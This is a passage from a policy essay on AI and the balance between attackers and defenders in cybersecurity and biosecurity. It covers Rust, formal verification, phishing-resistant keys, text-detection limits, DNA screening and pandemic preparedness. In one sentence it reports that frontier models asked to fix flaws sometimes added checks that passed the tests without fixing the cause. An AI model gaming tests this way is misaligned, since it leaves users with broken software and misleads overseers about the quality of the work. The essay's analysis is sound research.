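Protections that pass the test therefore suit a one-time window, while detection relies on a standing advantage. In biology, protective equipment is closer to hardening, and screening DNA orders is closer to detection. But most kinds of hardening only partly pass the test.

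### Memory-safe languages

If a C program reserves memory for ten numbers and a mistake lets someone write an eleventh, the extra number overwrites whatever is stored next to the reserved space. An attacker can often use this to take control of the program. Another common mistake is to keep using memory after the program has released it for reuse.

The programming language Rust prevents both mistakes in ordinary code. Its compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects code that might use released memory. The finished program also checks each attempt to access a list and stops if the position is past the end.

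Google adopted Rust for new parts of Android. Memory flaws found in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to under 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory flaws made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025, compared with an industry norm of about 70%.

Android now contains about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google has found one potential memory flaw. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. One flaw is a very small sample, but even if five or six were typical for that much code, the density would still be roughly 900 times lower. Researchers have also had less time to search the newer Rust code, but neither that nor the small sample comes close to explaining the difference.

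Google fixed that flaw before release. It was in "unsafe" Rust, where programmers can bypass some of the compiler's checks, for example to control hardware. About 4% of Android's Rust code is unsafe. A separate protection in Android would have stopped attackers from exploiting the flaw.

Writing new code in Rust, the safer language, doesn't seem to take more work than writing it in C++. Vander Stoep found that Rust changes spent 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that developers had to undo medium and large ones about a quarter as often. But Mozilla, which has used Rust for years, says it can't "stop everything to rewrite decades of C++ code".

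Memory safety also does not prevent other kinds of flaw. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. For example, a banking program might let one customer open another's account without misusing memory. A better model can find more of these bugs, even in code written in a memory-safe language.

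Better models can also find mistakes in the compiler. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Anthropic asked Claude to prove that ordinary Rust code is safe. Claude instead found dozens of exceptions, including a five-line program that reads released memory without unsafe code. Few programmers would write those five lines by accident, so the danger to existing software is probably small. Once the compiler's developers fix such a mistake, everyone who rebuilds a program with the new version regains the protection.

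### Software with a mathematical proof

Testers can try only some of the inputs a program might receive. With formal verification, developers prove mathematically that the program behaves correctly for all of them. They write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and a proof that the code meets it. A small program called a proof checker then checks every step of the proof.

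The best-known example is seL4, a kernel (the central part of an operating system, which controls everything else). Heiser (2026) calls it the first kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code is correct. According to seL4's own website, the proofs rule out whole classes of error, including memory overflows. If the proofs' assumptions hold, seL4 has no overflows for a better model to find.

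For years, the obstacle to formal verification was the labor it required. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the work of verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of code at 20 person-years. The proof ran to 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of code.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would change this. It doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. By 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reported a system that could prove up to 77.6% of seL4's theorems automatically.

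Three larger projects followed within a few months. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified parts of the encryption code behind the messaging app Signal. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries, code that many other programs reuse.

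| | What the proof covers | Length of proof | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, by hand | Kernel of 8,700 lines | 200,000 lines | 20 person-years |
| xv6, with AI | Kernel of 6,657 lines | 1.6 million lines | 102 days |
| Signal, with AI | Test program for one-to-one messages | 6.5 million lines | 4 weeks |
| 123 libraries, with AI | 239 existing tests | About 180 million lines | A few weeks |

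If both researchers worked on xv6 full time, they spent about 0.6 person-years. Their proof has about 240 lines for each line of the kernel, ten times the ratio for seL4, but nobody needs to read it because the computer checks it. They still had to plan the proof in detail, and their instructions to the AI were about three times as long as their paper.

The work also took less time than the lag between frontier and open-weight models, so a team could verify a small kernel within a single window. But xv6 has fewer than 7,000 lines of code, compared with about 40 million in Linux.

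### When the specification is wrong

A proof guarantees only what its specification states. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that certain commands on xv6 produce only the correct output, but they didn't prove that one program can't leak data to another. An attacker could therefore steal data without contradicting the theorem.

The proofs for the 123 libraries have a similar gap. Anthropic and Theorem started with existing fuzz tests, which run a library on random inputs. Claude proved that each test would finish normally for any input under 64 megabytes, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains. But each test uses the library in only one way. If a test opens, reads and closes a file, the proof covers that sequence, but a program that closes the file twice might still crash.

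*Pre-QED* (2026) confirms that such a proof can be valid while the library still has bugs. It offers broader specifications for 29 libraries, covering every permitted use, and invites other researchers to prove that the libraries meet them.

Every proof also relies on a description of the computer, which may be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a mistake in the standard description of the processor they used. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) notes that the library proofs don't cover faulty hardware or programs that do several things at once. The Signal proofs depend on 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. They also leave out much of Signal's library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

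One way to test a specification is to see whether it catches known flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, relays that the Signal project found no new flaws but correctly identified the known ones in older versions. This is good evidence that its specification is strict enough to be useful.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to writing the right specification. Their company has a commercial interest in verification, but the examples above support their conclusion. Verified software passes the hardening test for the properties in its specification, but a better model may help attackers find weaknesses the specification doesn't cover.

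Attackers might also try to fool the proof checker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents found flaws in the checker of Lean, a widely used language for proofs. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, so a false proof would have to get past all of them. Claude wrote one of the four, under close human supervision, along with a proof that its method is consistent.

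Developers must also update a proof whenever they change the program. This used to be a strong reason not to verify software that changes often, but AI has made updating proofs much less work. Microsoft is rewriting its main encryption library in Rust and verifying it in Lean, and a presentation by Lean (2026) quotes Son Ho, an engineer on the project: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." But verified code protects people only if they use it, and *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists lack of adoption as a barrier that may remain even when the tools are good and cheap.

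### Login keys that cannot be phished

In a phishing attack, a criminal tricks someone into typing a password into a fake website. A one-time code sent by text message doesn't reliably prevent this, because the fake site can collect the code too and pass it to the real site within seconds.

When a user registers a passkey or physical security key with a website, the device creates two linked numbers. It keeps one secret and gives the other to the website. At each login, the website sends a random challenge, and the device signs it with the secret number. The website checks the signature with the number it received.

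The browser also sends the device the web address the user is visiting, and the device signs only for the address where the user registered. A fake page has a different address, so the criminal never gets a usable signature. A better model can make the page more convincing to a person, but that doesn't affect whether the device signs.

In 2022, attackers sent fake login messages to Cloudflare employees, and three employees typed in their passwords. The attackers still couldn't log in, because every account also required a physical key. In 2018, Google had reported that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring such keys in early 2017. Both cases predate today's models, but this matters little because the keys protect accounts even when nobody spots the fraud.

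Attackers can bypass the key. Many websites let users who have lost their key log in with a password and a text message, which brings back the old weakness. Malware can also steal the file that keeps a user logged in. And an attacker can call the help desk, pretend to be an employee and ask for a new key. Criminals reportedly got into the casino company MGM Resorts in 2023 by calling its help desk. Voice cloning makes these calls easier, so an organisation that installs login keys also needs a recovery process that doesn't depend on recognising a voice.

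### Dividing up a network

If a hospital segments its network, an infected file on a receptionist's computer can't spread directly to the scanners. A better AI model doesn't help an attacker send data over a connection that the network blocks.

But hospitals need some connections. Scanners have to send images to doctors, and an attacker who controls a doctor's computer can use the same route. Segmentation therefore usually reduces the damage from a break-in rather than preventing the break-in, and in Faghani's simulation it reduced overall risk less than faster repair did.

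Hardening also tends to weaken over time through what engineers call configuration drift. Suppose a hospital starts with 50 permitted connections. Every month its staff open a few more for temporary work and forget to close one. After five years the network has 110 open connections, and more than half serve no purpose. An attacker with a better model may more quickly find a route through the forgotten ones.

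Segmentation can then seem to fail the hardening test, but only because the hospital's settings have changed. The hospital can fix this by comparing the network with the approved list about once a month and closing anything that isn't on it. This work is continual, but it doesn't require a better model than the attacker has.

### Why detection becomes a contest

Early antivirus programs compared each file with a list of known malicious files. Attackers responded by slightly changing each copy of their software so that it looked new. Security companies then began to look for suspicious behaviour, and attackers learned to imitate normal behaviour.

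Attackers have an advantage in this contest because they can often buy the same security products as their victims. They can test new malware on those products in private until something evades detection, and defenders never see the failed attempts. Guo and colleagues cite research in which language models wrote working malicious programs, including ransomware, over 70% of which evaded the scanners on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products.

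Phishing has also become harder to detect. Companies used to teach their staff to look for spelling mistakes and odd phrasing, which a language model can easily avoid. Guo and colleagues also cite studies in which social engineering (attacks that trick people) rose by 135% and voice phishing by 260% after ChatGPT came into use. The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the increases, and Bengio and colleagues caution that systematic data on AI-assisted fraud is limited.

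Defenders who get each new model first can use it to produce the kinds of email or malicious software that attackers will be able to make some months later, and train their filters on these examples in advance. But attackers may use the model in ways defenders didn't think of, and defenders have to repeat the exercise with every new model.

### The limit on detecting machine-written text

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan and colleagues derived a mathematical limit on how well AI-generated text can be detected. The limit applies to every possible detector, including those not yet invented.

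For any collection of possible passages, a person and a machine each have some probability of writing a passage in it. The distance d between human and machine writing is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all collections. It ranges from 0, when their writing is statistically identical, to 1, when the two never write the same passage.

A detector works by flagging some collection of passages. If it wrongly flags a share x of human passages, it can flag at most x + d of the machine's passages, because no collection separates the two by more than d. Averaging this limit over all values of x, and remembering that no detector can catch more than 100%, gives

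detector's score ≤ 1/2 + d − d²/2.

The score is the chance that the detector rates a random machine passage as more machine-like than a random human one. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

| Distance d | Most machine text it can catch if it wrongly flags 1% of human text | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 91% | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 0.875 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 0.595 |
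| 0 | 1% | 0.5 |

As machine writing becomes more like human writing, the accuracy of even the best possible detector approaches that of random guessing. Sadasivan and colleagues also found that paraphrasing machine-written text with another model made several existing detectors much less accurate.

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty and colleagues replied that a detector can be much more accurate if it has more text from the same source. Suppose a certain phrase appears in 55% of a machine's passages and 45% of a person's, with no other difference between them. A detector given one passage will be right 55% of the time. If it has 25 passages and goes by whether the phrase appears in most of them, it will be right about 69% of the time, rising to 84% with 100 passages and 98% with 400.

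Both results are correct but apply to different situations. A social network can examine hundreds of posts from one account, but a bank clerk may receive only one email from a fraudster. The reply also assumes that the passages are independent and come from the same source, and a careful attacker can get around this assumption by using many accounts. If a new model halves the distance d, the detector needs about four times as many passages to do equally well.

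The theorem doesn't establish that machine writing is close to human writing in practice, and later studies suggest the two still differed noticeably in 2025. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people who often use ChatGPT for writing to judge whether each of 300 articles was written by a human or a machine. The majority vote of the best five misjudged only one article, even though some of the machine-written ones had been paraphrased. Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that the best commercial detector made very few mistakes on longer passages, while some other detectors did much worse.

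In *RAID*, Dugan and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on over six million machine-written texts and found that text from unfamiliar models, or simple changes to a text, could easily fool them. Good detection was possible in 2025, but detectors needed updates as models changed, which suggests that detection fails the hardening test.

### Fake media and signed originals

Detectors for fake pictures, video and sound have the same trouble with new material. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra and colleagues tested freely available detectors on fakes shared online in 2024. The detectors' scores were 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older test sets. Commercial detectors and detectors retrained on the new material did better, but neither matched human forensic experts.

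Another approach is to prove where genuine material came from. Under a standard called C2PA, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of a picture's origin and edits. If anyone alters the picture afterwards, it no longer matches the signature. A better image model makes more realistic fakes, but it can't produce a valid signature without the camera's secret key, so signed provenance passes the hardening test.

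However, a signature confirms only which device or program handled the picture. Someone can point a signing camera at a screen that shows a fake. In 2025 a photographer found a way to make one Nikon camera sign a picture it hadn't taken, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued.

Most genuine pictures have no signature, so a missing one is weak evidence that a picture is fake. Many websites also remove the record when users upload a file. When *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight social platforms in 2025, only one gave users any sign that the video was artificial.

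AI developers can also put a hidden watermark in their models' output. But someone who runs an open-weight model can often switch it off, so watermarks work best for output from closed models.

Provenance is most useful when a sender, such as a news agency or a bank, wants people to recognise its genuine material. It is much less useful for a video from an unknown witness, who may have good reasons not to sign it. Journalists still need to judge whether that video is genuine, and a detector may help.

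### What detection can do that hardening can't

Some attacks don't rely on a flaw that defenders could fix. A hospital clerk who is allowed to read patient records may start to sell them, and the hospital can't block the clerk's access without stopping the clerk's work. But it can notice when someone who normally opens 30 records a day opens 3,000.

Defenders have an advantage here because they know what is normal on their own network. An intruder doesn't know at first that the payroll computer never contacts the scanners, or that nobody in the accounts department works at night. A better model can help the intruder explore more carefully, but the intruder still has to learn these facts from inside the network, and looking around leaves traces that defenders can notice.

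Defenders can also set traps. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at a laboratory in California, noticed an intruder searching for military secrets. Stoll filled files with invented documents about a defence project, and the intruder stayed connected long enough for the authorities to trace the call to West Germany.

A company might leave fake passwords on its network. No employee has any reason to use one, so any attempt to use one is almost certainly an attack. If a company has 10 real administrator passwords and 90 fake ones, an intruder who can't tell them apart has a 90% chance of triggering the alarm on the first attempt. Such traps therefore pass more of the hardening test than most detection does, but they fail if a better model can recognise the fakes.

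Detection is also necessary until hardening is finished. A water company that needs 18 months to replace its control computers must monitor the old ones in the meantime. It should still do some monitoring afterwards, because hardening can contain unnoticed mistakes. Android's developers learned of their Rust flaw partly because another layer of protection turned a silent error into a visible crash.

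### What each costs over time

Hardening usually costs more than detection at the start but less each year after that. Suppose a company makes hospital software that includes a 200,000-line C program for opening medical images. The company spends $600,000 a year monitoring the program for attacks and repairing its memory flaws.

Rewriting the software in Rust by hand would cost $4 million and take two years, during which the company would still have to pay for monitoring. After that, the remaining work would cost $100,000 a year. With a good AI model, the rewrite might cost $1 million and take six months. All these figures are invented.

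| Total cost after | Monitor and repair | Rewrite by hand | Rewrite with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $1.2 million | $5.2 million | $1.45 million |
| 5 years | $3 million | $5.5 million | $1.75 million |
| 10 years | $6 million | $6 million | $2.25 million |

Rewriting the program by hand takes ten years to pay for itself. Few companies would choose that, especially if they expected to replace the program sooner. A rewrite done with AI pays for itself in two and a half years, and even sooner if attackers' models improve and the cost of monitoring rises.

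Lasting hardening connects the two readings of the lag, because defenders can use temporary access to a better model to build protection that remains after their lead ends. They can also do this work without a lead. If an open-weight model can rewrite old code, it is as useful to a company for that job as a closed one, and attackers having the same model doesn't undo the improvement.

The saving is real only if the AI's work is good. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complex flaws. Both had a low success rate. They often closed only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the cause. Sometimes they changed how the program behaved.

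Results on six difficult flaws are weak evidence about routine repairs, and newer models may do better. But the same mistakes could ruin a rewrite in Rust. The compiler would reject many memory errors, and a proof could rule out others, but someone would still have to check that the new program displays a patient's scan correctly.

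## Biological threats, where a better model may not help in time

A programmer can test a repaired program in minutes and send it to millions of computers the same day. A vaccine takes far longer, because people have to test it on volunteers, manufacture it and inject it, and a contagious disease keeps spreading in the meantime. Defenders could therefore have a much better model than the attacker and still be too late, which makes biology the hardest case for a standing advantage.

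### From a design to an injection

Design took up very little of the time needed to develop the first Covid-19 vaccines. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled on its vaccine design two days later. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, and US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. An AI model that produced the design instantly would have saved two of the 342 days between the genome's publication and the vaccine's authorisation.

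A better model might save more time with an unfamiliar disease. Moderna could move quickly because scientists had studied related viruses for years and already knew which part to target. But trials and manufacturing would still come afterwards. OpenAI says that most advances in biology depend on laboratory experiments, whereas people can check mathematical ideas without them.

If cases double every k days and nothing else changes, there are 2^(t/k) times as many after t days. The table shows how much an outbreak grows before protection arrives. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, wants to be able to produce a new vaccine within 100 days.

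| Days until protection arrives | Growth if cases double every 7 days | Growth if cases double every 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 times | 4 times |
| 60 | 380 times | 20 times |
| 100 | 20,000 times | 140 times |

If a vaccine takes 100 days, halving the outbreak's growth rate does more good than getting the vaccine 40 days sooner. Cases multiply by 140 before the vaccine arrives if growth is halved, and by 380 if the vaccine comes sooner. A better model might help save those 40 days, but slowing the outbreak depends mostly on masks, ventilation and early warning.

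The defender also has the harder task, which may be why even the better protein predictor in the earlier example from Pilz and colleagues might not find a cure. The attacker needs one agent that does harm, while the defender needs a treatment for that particular agent that is safe for patients and can be made in quantity. A lead of a few months in model quality may not make up for this difference in difficulty.

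### Does biology favour the attacker?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that cures for engineered pathogens would lag behind new threats because they are complex and slow to develop. Pathogens also copy themselves, so a small release can grow into a worldwide disaster before any countermeasure works. The three conclude that governments must restrict access to AI systems that can engineer such pathogens. Toner wrote her essay on adaptation buffers partly as a reply to their paper.

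Their point about speed is strong. They add that many viruses still have no cure, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a disease without a cure can still be controlled if people are protected before they are exposed. Doctors can't cure measles or polio, yet vaccination has made both rare in most countries.

The biosecurity study that Bengio and colleagues cite suggests the same conclusion, but it is only one study, and they treat the future balance as uncertain.

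A standing advantage is also harder to sustain in biology, where there may be no lead to renew. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, an advanced model for predicting protein structures, took about a thousandth of the computation of GPT-3, released the same year. Developers of specialised biological tools therefore don't need a frontier company's budget, and many give their tools away. Bengio and colleagues report a study that judged 23% of the best-performing tools to have high potential for misuse, and found 61.5% of those fully open source. About one in seven of the best tools was therefore both risky and available to anyone, with no lag. Another survey found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 biological tools.

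The lag still applies to general-purpose models, which matter because they can explain and operate these tools for untrained people. Researchers don't yet know how much this helps a beginner.

### Faster medicine and difficult attacks

One reply to Hendrycks and colleagues is that AI will speed up defence too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that the models that cause concern also accelerate vaccine and antimicrobial design, diagnostics and disease monitoring. Indiscriminate restrictions would sacrifice those benefits, which are themselves a form of biosecurity.

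This is a good argument against restricting everything, but a weaker one for relying on a lead. AI helps most with research that scientists can finish before an attack. Toner suggests a universal flu vaccine and broad-spectrum antivirals, drugs that work against many viruses. Once such a drug is stockpiled, it helps patients whatever model the attacker used. After an attack begins, the slow steps matter more. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) therefore recommends that US agencies build the capacity to turn a model's output into usable treatments, and decide in advance who can approve them in an emergency.

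Another reply is that biological attacks are hard to carry out, even with AI, because an attacker needs equipment, materials and practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps with practical skill. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a series of laboratory tasks without an instructor. Half could use the internet and leading AI models with the safety classifiers switched off. The rest could use only the internet.

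Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, though people with AI tended to get further before they failed. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

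The result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025 but is much weaker evidence about those of December 2026, and so few people finished that the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. The trial ended in August 2025 and the results came out in February 2026, a delay about as long as open-weight models take to catch up. METR (2026) observes that in-depth studies like this often don't fit into commercial release cycles.

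Results from biology tasks done on a computer are also less comforting. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI outperformed experts as well as beginners who had only the internet. So AI seems to have closed the gap in knowledge faster than the gap in practical skill. Laboratory automation could narrow the skill gap too.

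In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical future trial showing a fivefold benefit from AI with a doubled chance of a human-caused outbreak. Presumably they expected other obstacles to stop many would-be attackers.

Practical difficulty helps defenders by keeping the number of attempts low, and a lead protects far better against a few attempts than against a thousand. But defenders don't control that difficulty, and it could shrink without anyone noticing until the results of a trial come out six months later.

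### Measures that work against any airborne pathogen

Toner's suggestions for biosecurity include stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and factories that can scale up quickly. Bengio and colleagues mention similar measures, including reducing indoor disease transmission. Most of these are forms of hardening. A respirator that filters out one airborne virus also filters out others, including new ones.

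The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Measure | Time to deploy | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiled respirators | Months to buy, days to hand out | Some stocks exist, but their size is often secret |
| Cleaner indoor air | Days for portable filters, decades for most buildings | A US standard exists, but it is largely voluntary |
| Germicidal light | Weeks for one building, years for a country | On sale but uncommon |
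| Wastewater monitoring | Months for known diseases, years for unknown ones | Routine for known diseases, small-scale for unknown ones |
| Reserve manufacturing | About three years for a new factory | Some capacity in Europe, with gaps in the United States |

An N95 respirator filters out at least 95% of fine airborne particles if it fits well. In early 2020, the US national stockpile held at most about 1% of the 3.5 billion respirators that officials thought a severe pandemic would require. The manufacturer 3M doubled its worldwide output within about two months, but only to about 100 million a month.

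Reusable respirators would make the problem much smaller. A country with 20 million essential workers would need about 3.6 billion disposable respirators to give each worker one a day for six months. It would need only 20 million reusable ones, plus spare filters. At $30 apiece, the reusable respirators would cost $600 million. A government could plausibly buy them within a year and store them near the workers, who then wouldn't depend on deliveries during an outbreak. Governments rarely publish full inventories, so outsiders can't easily tell how much better prepared they are now than in 2020.

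If an infected person releases particles into a room at a steady rate, their concentration settles at a level inversely proportional to the rate at which clean air replaces the old. Raising that replacement rate from two air changes an hour to six cuts the concentration to about a third. Faster air replacement doesn't help much when two people are talking face to face.

A school can plug in portable air filters within a week, but changing a building's ventilation takes longer. If owners do it only when a system wears out after 20 years, a country upgrades 5% of its buildings a year. In 2023, ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard for controlling infectious particles indoors, but owners have to follow it only where a local code or contract requires it.

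**Germicidal light.** Some hospitals have used ultraviolet lamps near the ceiling against tuberculosis for decades. A newer type, far-UVC, appears safe enough to use in occupied rooms, though researchers still want more evidence about long-term exposure and the ozone it produces. It worked very well in test chambers, but evidence from everyday settings is weaker. In an Australian trial of germicidal lamps in care homes, published in 2025, infections did not fall significantly on the main measure, although a secondary analysis found about 12% fewer. People in care homes also infect each other in rooms without lamps, so partial coverage may achieve little.

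**Wastewater.** Sewage can reveal an outbreak before many patients have seen a doctor. If cases double every week, two weeks' extra warning lets the response begin when there are a quarter as many. The United States has monitored sewage nationally since 2020, but mostly with tests for particular diseases. A laboratory can instead sequence all the genetic material in each sample and look for any sequence that is becoming more common, which doesn't require a list of known threats. That costs more, and so far it has been done mainly in pilot projects.

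*Transforming American Biosecurity* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) concludes that the US system is structurally unable to detect and respond to certain classes of threat. In August, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall and McQuade, 2026) was still addressing how the country should build, finance and govern a continuous monitoring system.

**Reserve manufacturing.** Britain reached an agreement with Moderna in December 2022 for a vaccine factory, which opened in September 2025 and can make up to 250 million doses a year in a pandemic. The European Union has paid manufacturers since 2023 to keep capacity ready. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* calls for a distributed network of such sites in the United States.

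A factory kept in reserve may not be ready when it is needed. The US government had paid for years to keep a plant in Baltimore available for emergencies. When the plant began making Covid-19 vaccines, workers mixed up ingredients from two companies' products and spoiled about 15 million doses. Reserve factories probably need to make something routinely to keep their staff practised. They also need a vaccine design that works, so their usefulness depends more on the particular pathogen than a respirator's does.

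### DNA screening, a lasting institution with a detector inside

Scientists often order DNA from companies that make it to specification. To screen an order, the company compares it with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (June 2026) describes screening as one of the most effective near-term defences, but says that most of it was still voluntary and uneven.

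*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested the comparison step by using open-source AI tools to redesign proteins of concern on a computer. Existing screening software could not reliably recognise the results. The researchers then helped to write and distribute improvements, which greatly raised detection rates. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the confidential work on fixes took ten months, and the researchers delayed publication until screening companies had widely adopted the fixes. A non-profit organisation now controls access to the sensitive data. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the improved software still missed a small fraction of the redesigned sequences.

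The researchers used tools that anyone could download, so their model was no better than one an attacker could get. They succeeded because they looked for the flaw first and kept it secret until the fix was in place. This suggests that screening can work even when attackers have equally good models, as long as someone keeps testing and updating it. It is weak evidence that defenders need a permanent lead in AI. However, the researchers worked only on computers, so they didn't establish how many of the redesigned proteins would have functioned, and later tools may be harder to counter.

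Customer checks and record keeping last longer than other parts of screening, because a better protein design tool doesn't change who the customer is or erase a company's records. The new US policy of 5 November 2026 covers both these protections and the detection of dangerous sequences. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, who must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The US standards agency NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening software with simulated attacks, but only if it has the money. Without updates, a detector will gradually stop working even if every supplier keeps using it.

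The policy doesn't bind privately funded buyers, but bills in both houses of Congress could extend screening to them. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of American DNA manufacturers have signed an open letter for mandatory screening, published in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Hopkins (2026) writes in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep their access to the American market, without waiting for a treaty.

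Even supporters of screening don't expect complete coverage soon. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want attackers to be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through. Otherwise, 80% coverage would protect much less than it appears to, because an attacker could choose from the other 20%.

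### When building takes longer than the lag

The history of DNA screening gives little hope that defenders can finish adapting within one lag. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces that history back to a 2002 experiment that exposed the risk, and describes what followed as a series of reactive steps. The latest step began with an executive order in May 2025 and takes full effect in October 2027, 29 months later.

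Suppose open-weight models gain a dangerous biological skill six months after frontier models do. Nobody has measured this lag for biology as carefully as for cyberattacks. If work starts only when the frontier model appears, an order for respirators might arrive roughly in time. Screening on the American timetable would be 23 months late, and a new vaccine factory about 30 months late. Owners who replace ventilation only when it wears out would have upgraded 2.5% of buildings in those six months.

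During those months, people would depend mainly on the difficulty of carrying out an attack, the police finding the plot, and whatever protection already existed. A better model would help doctors and scientists respond, but probably not fast enough to stop the first wave of a contagious disease. Delaying the spread of the dangerous skill therefore matters more in biology than in domains where defenders can finish their work quickly.

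The lag fits biology better as a one-time window to adapt than as a standing advantage for defenders, because most protections that work in time would also work if attackers had equally good models. But the window is too short if governments start preparing only once a frontier model poses the threat. They can justify starting earlier, without knowing what the next model will be able to do, because respirators, clean air and sewage monitoring would also save lives in a natural influenza pandemic. Until enough of this protection exists, the lag is not a dependable defence against an engineered pandemic on either view.

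## What it takes to keep the lag open

A country that needs years to stockpile respirators and screen DNA orders could try to gain time by slowing the spread of dangerous AI capabilities. The delay can end once the country has finished preparing for a particular capability. But if defenders rely on having a better model than attackers do, someone has to protect that lead indefinitely, with every new model.

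### Chips, weights and safeguards

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a detailed programme for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states. They call it nonproliferation, after the controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

One proposal is to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names each chip's recipient, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. Chips could also estimate their location by timing signals from several known locations, and shut down if they were in a country where they weren't allowed.

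Hendrycks and colleagues propose that companies protect the weights of their models from criminals and from employees who want to release them on principle. They don't propose trying to keep out the strongest states, because that could take years and drive away many researchers. They think publishing the weights may be far worse than theft by a rival superpower, since terrorists could then use the model too, so they suggest an international agreement not to release the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

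The last part of the programme covers models that the public can use. Developers would train these models to refuse dangerous requests. They would also filter inputs and outputs, and verify customers who need risky capabilities for research. Governments would test these safeguards, and developers would be presumed partly responsible if someone misused their model to cause great harm.

Most of this does nothing about a capable model that a foreign company chooses to publish, so the programme depends heavily on the agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to cooperate out of self-preservation, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on weapons of mass destruction. That is plausible for engineered viruses, which threaten everyone. It is less plausible for hacking, because militaries want capabilities like that, as Hendrycks and colleagues themselves argue when they object to a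 moratorium on AI development.

### Why a fixed capability gets harder to control

Toner asks what would have happened if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept falling. At first, governments could have tracked large stocks of uranium and the plants that enrich it. Eventually they would have had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium. Control would have become more invasive and less effective every year. AI is following this hypothetical path, because the cost of reproducing a given capability keeps falling.

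Suppose that training a model with a dangerous skill takes 100,000 chips today, and that the number falls tenfold each year. At first, inspectors can focus on a handful of data centres. After four years, ten chips are enough, and inspectors would have to check university departments and small businesses all over the world.

Toner thinks export controls on chips make more sense when the target is frontier AI, because they can limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips but can't stop someone from stacking eight in a basement. She also doubts location-reporting chips would stop terrorists, but thinks they might help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

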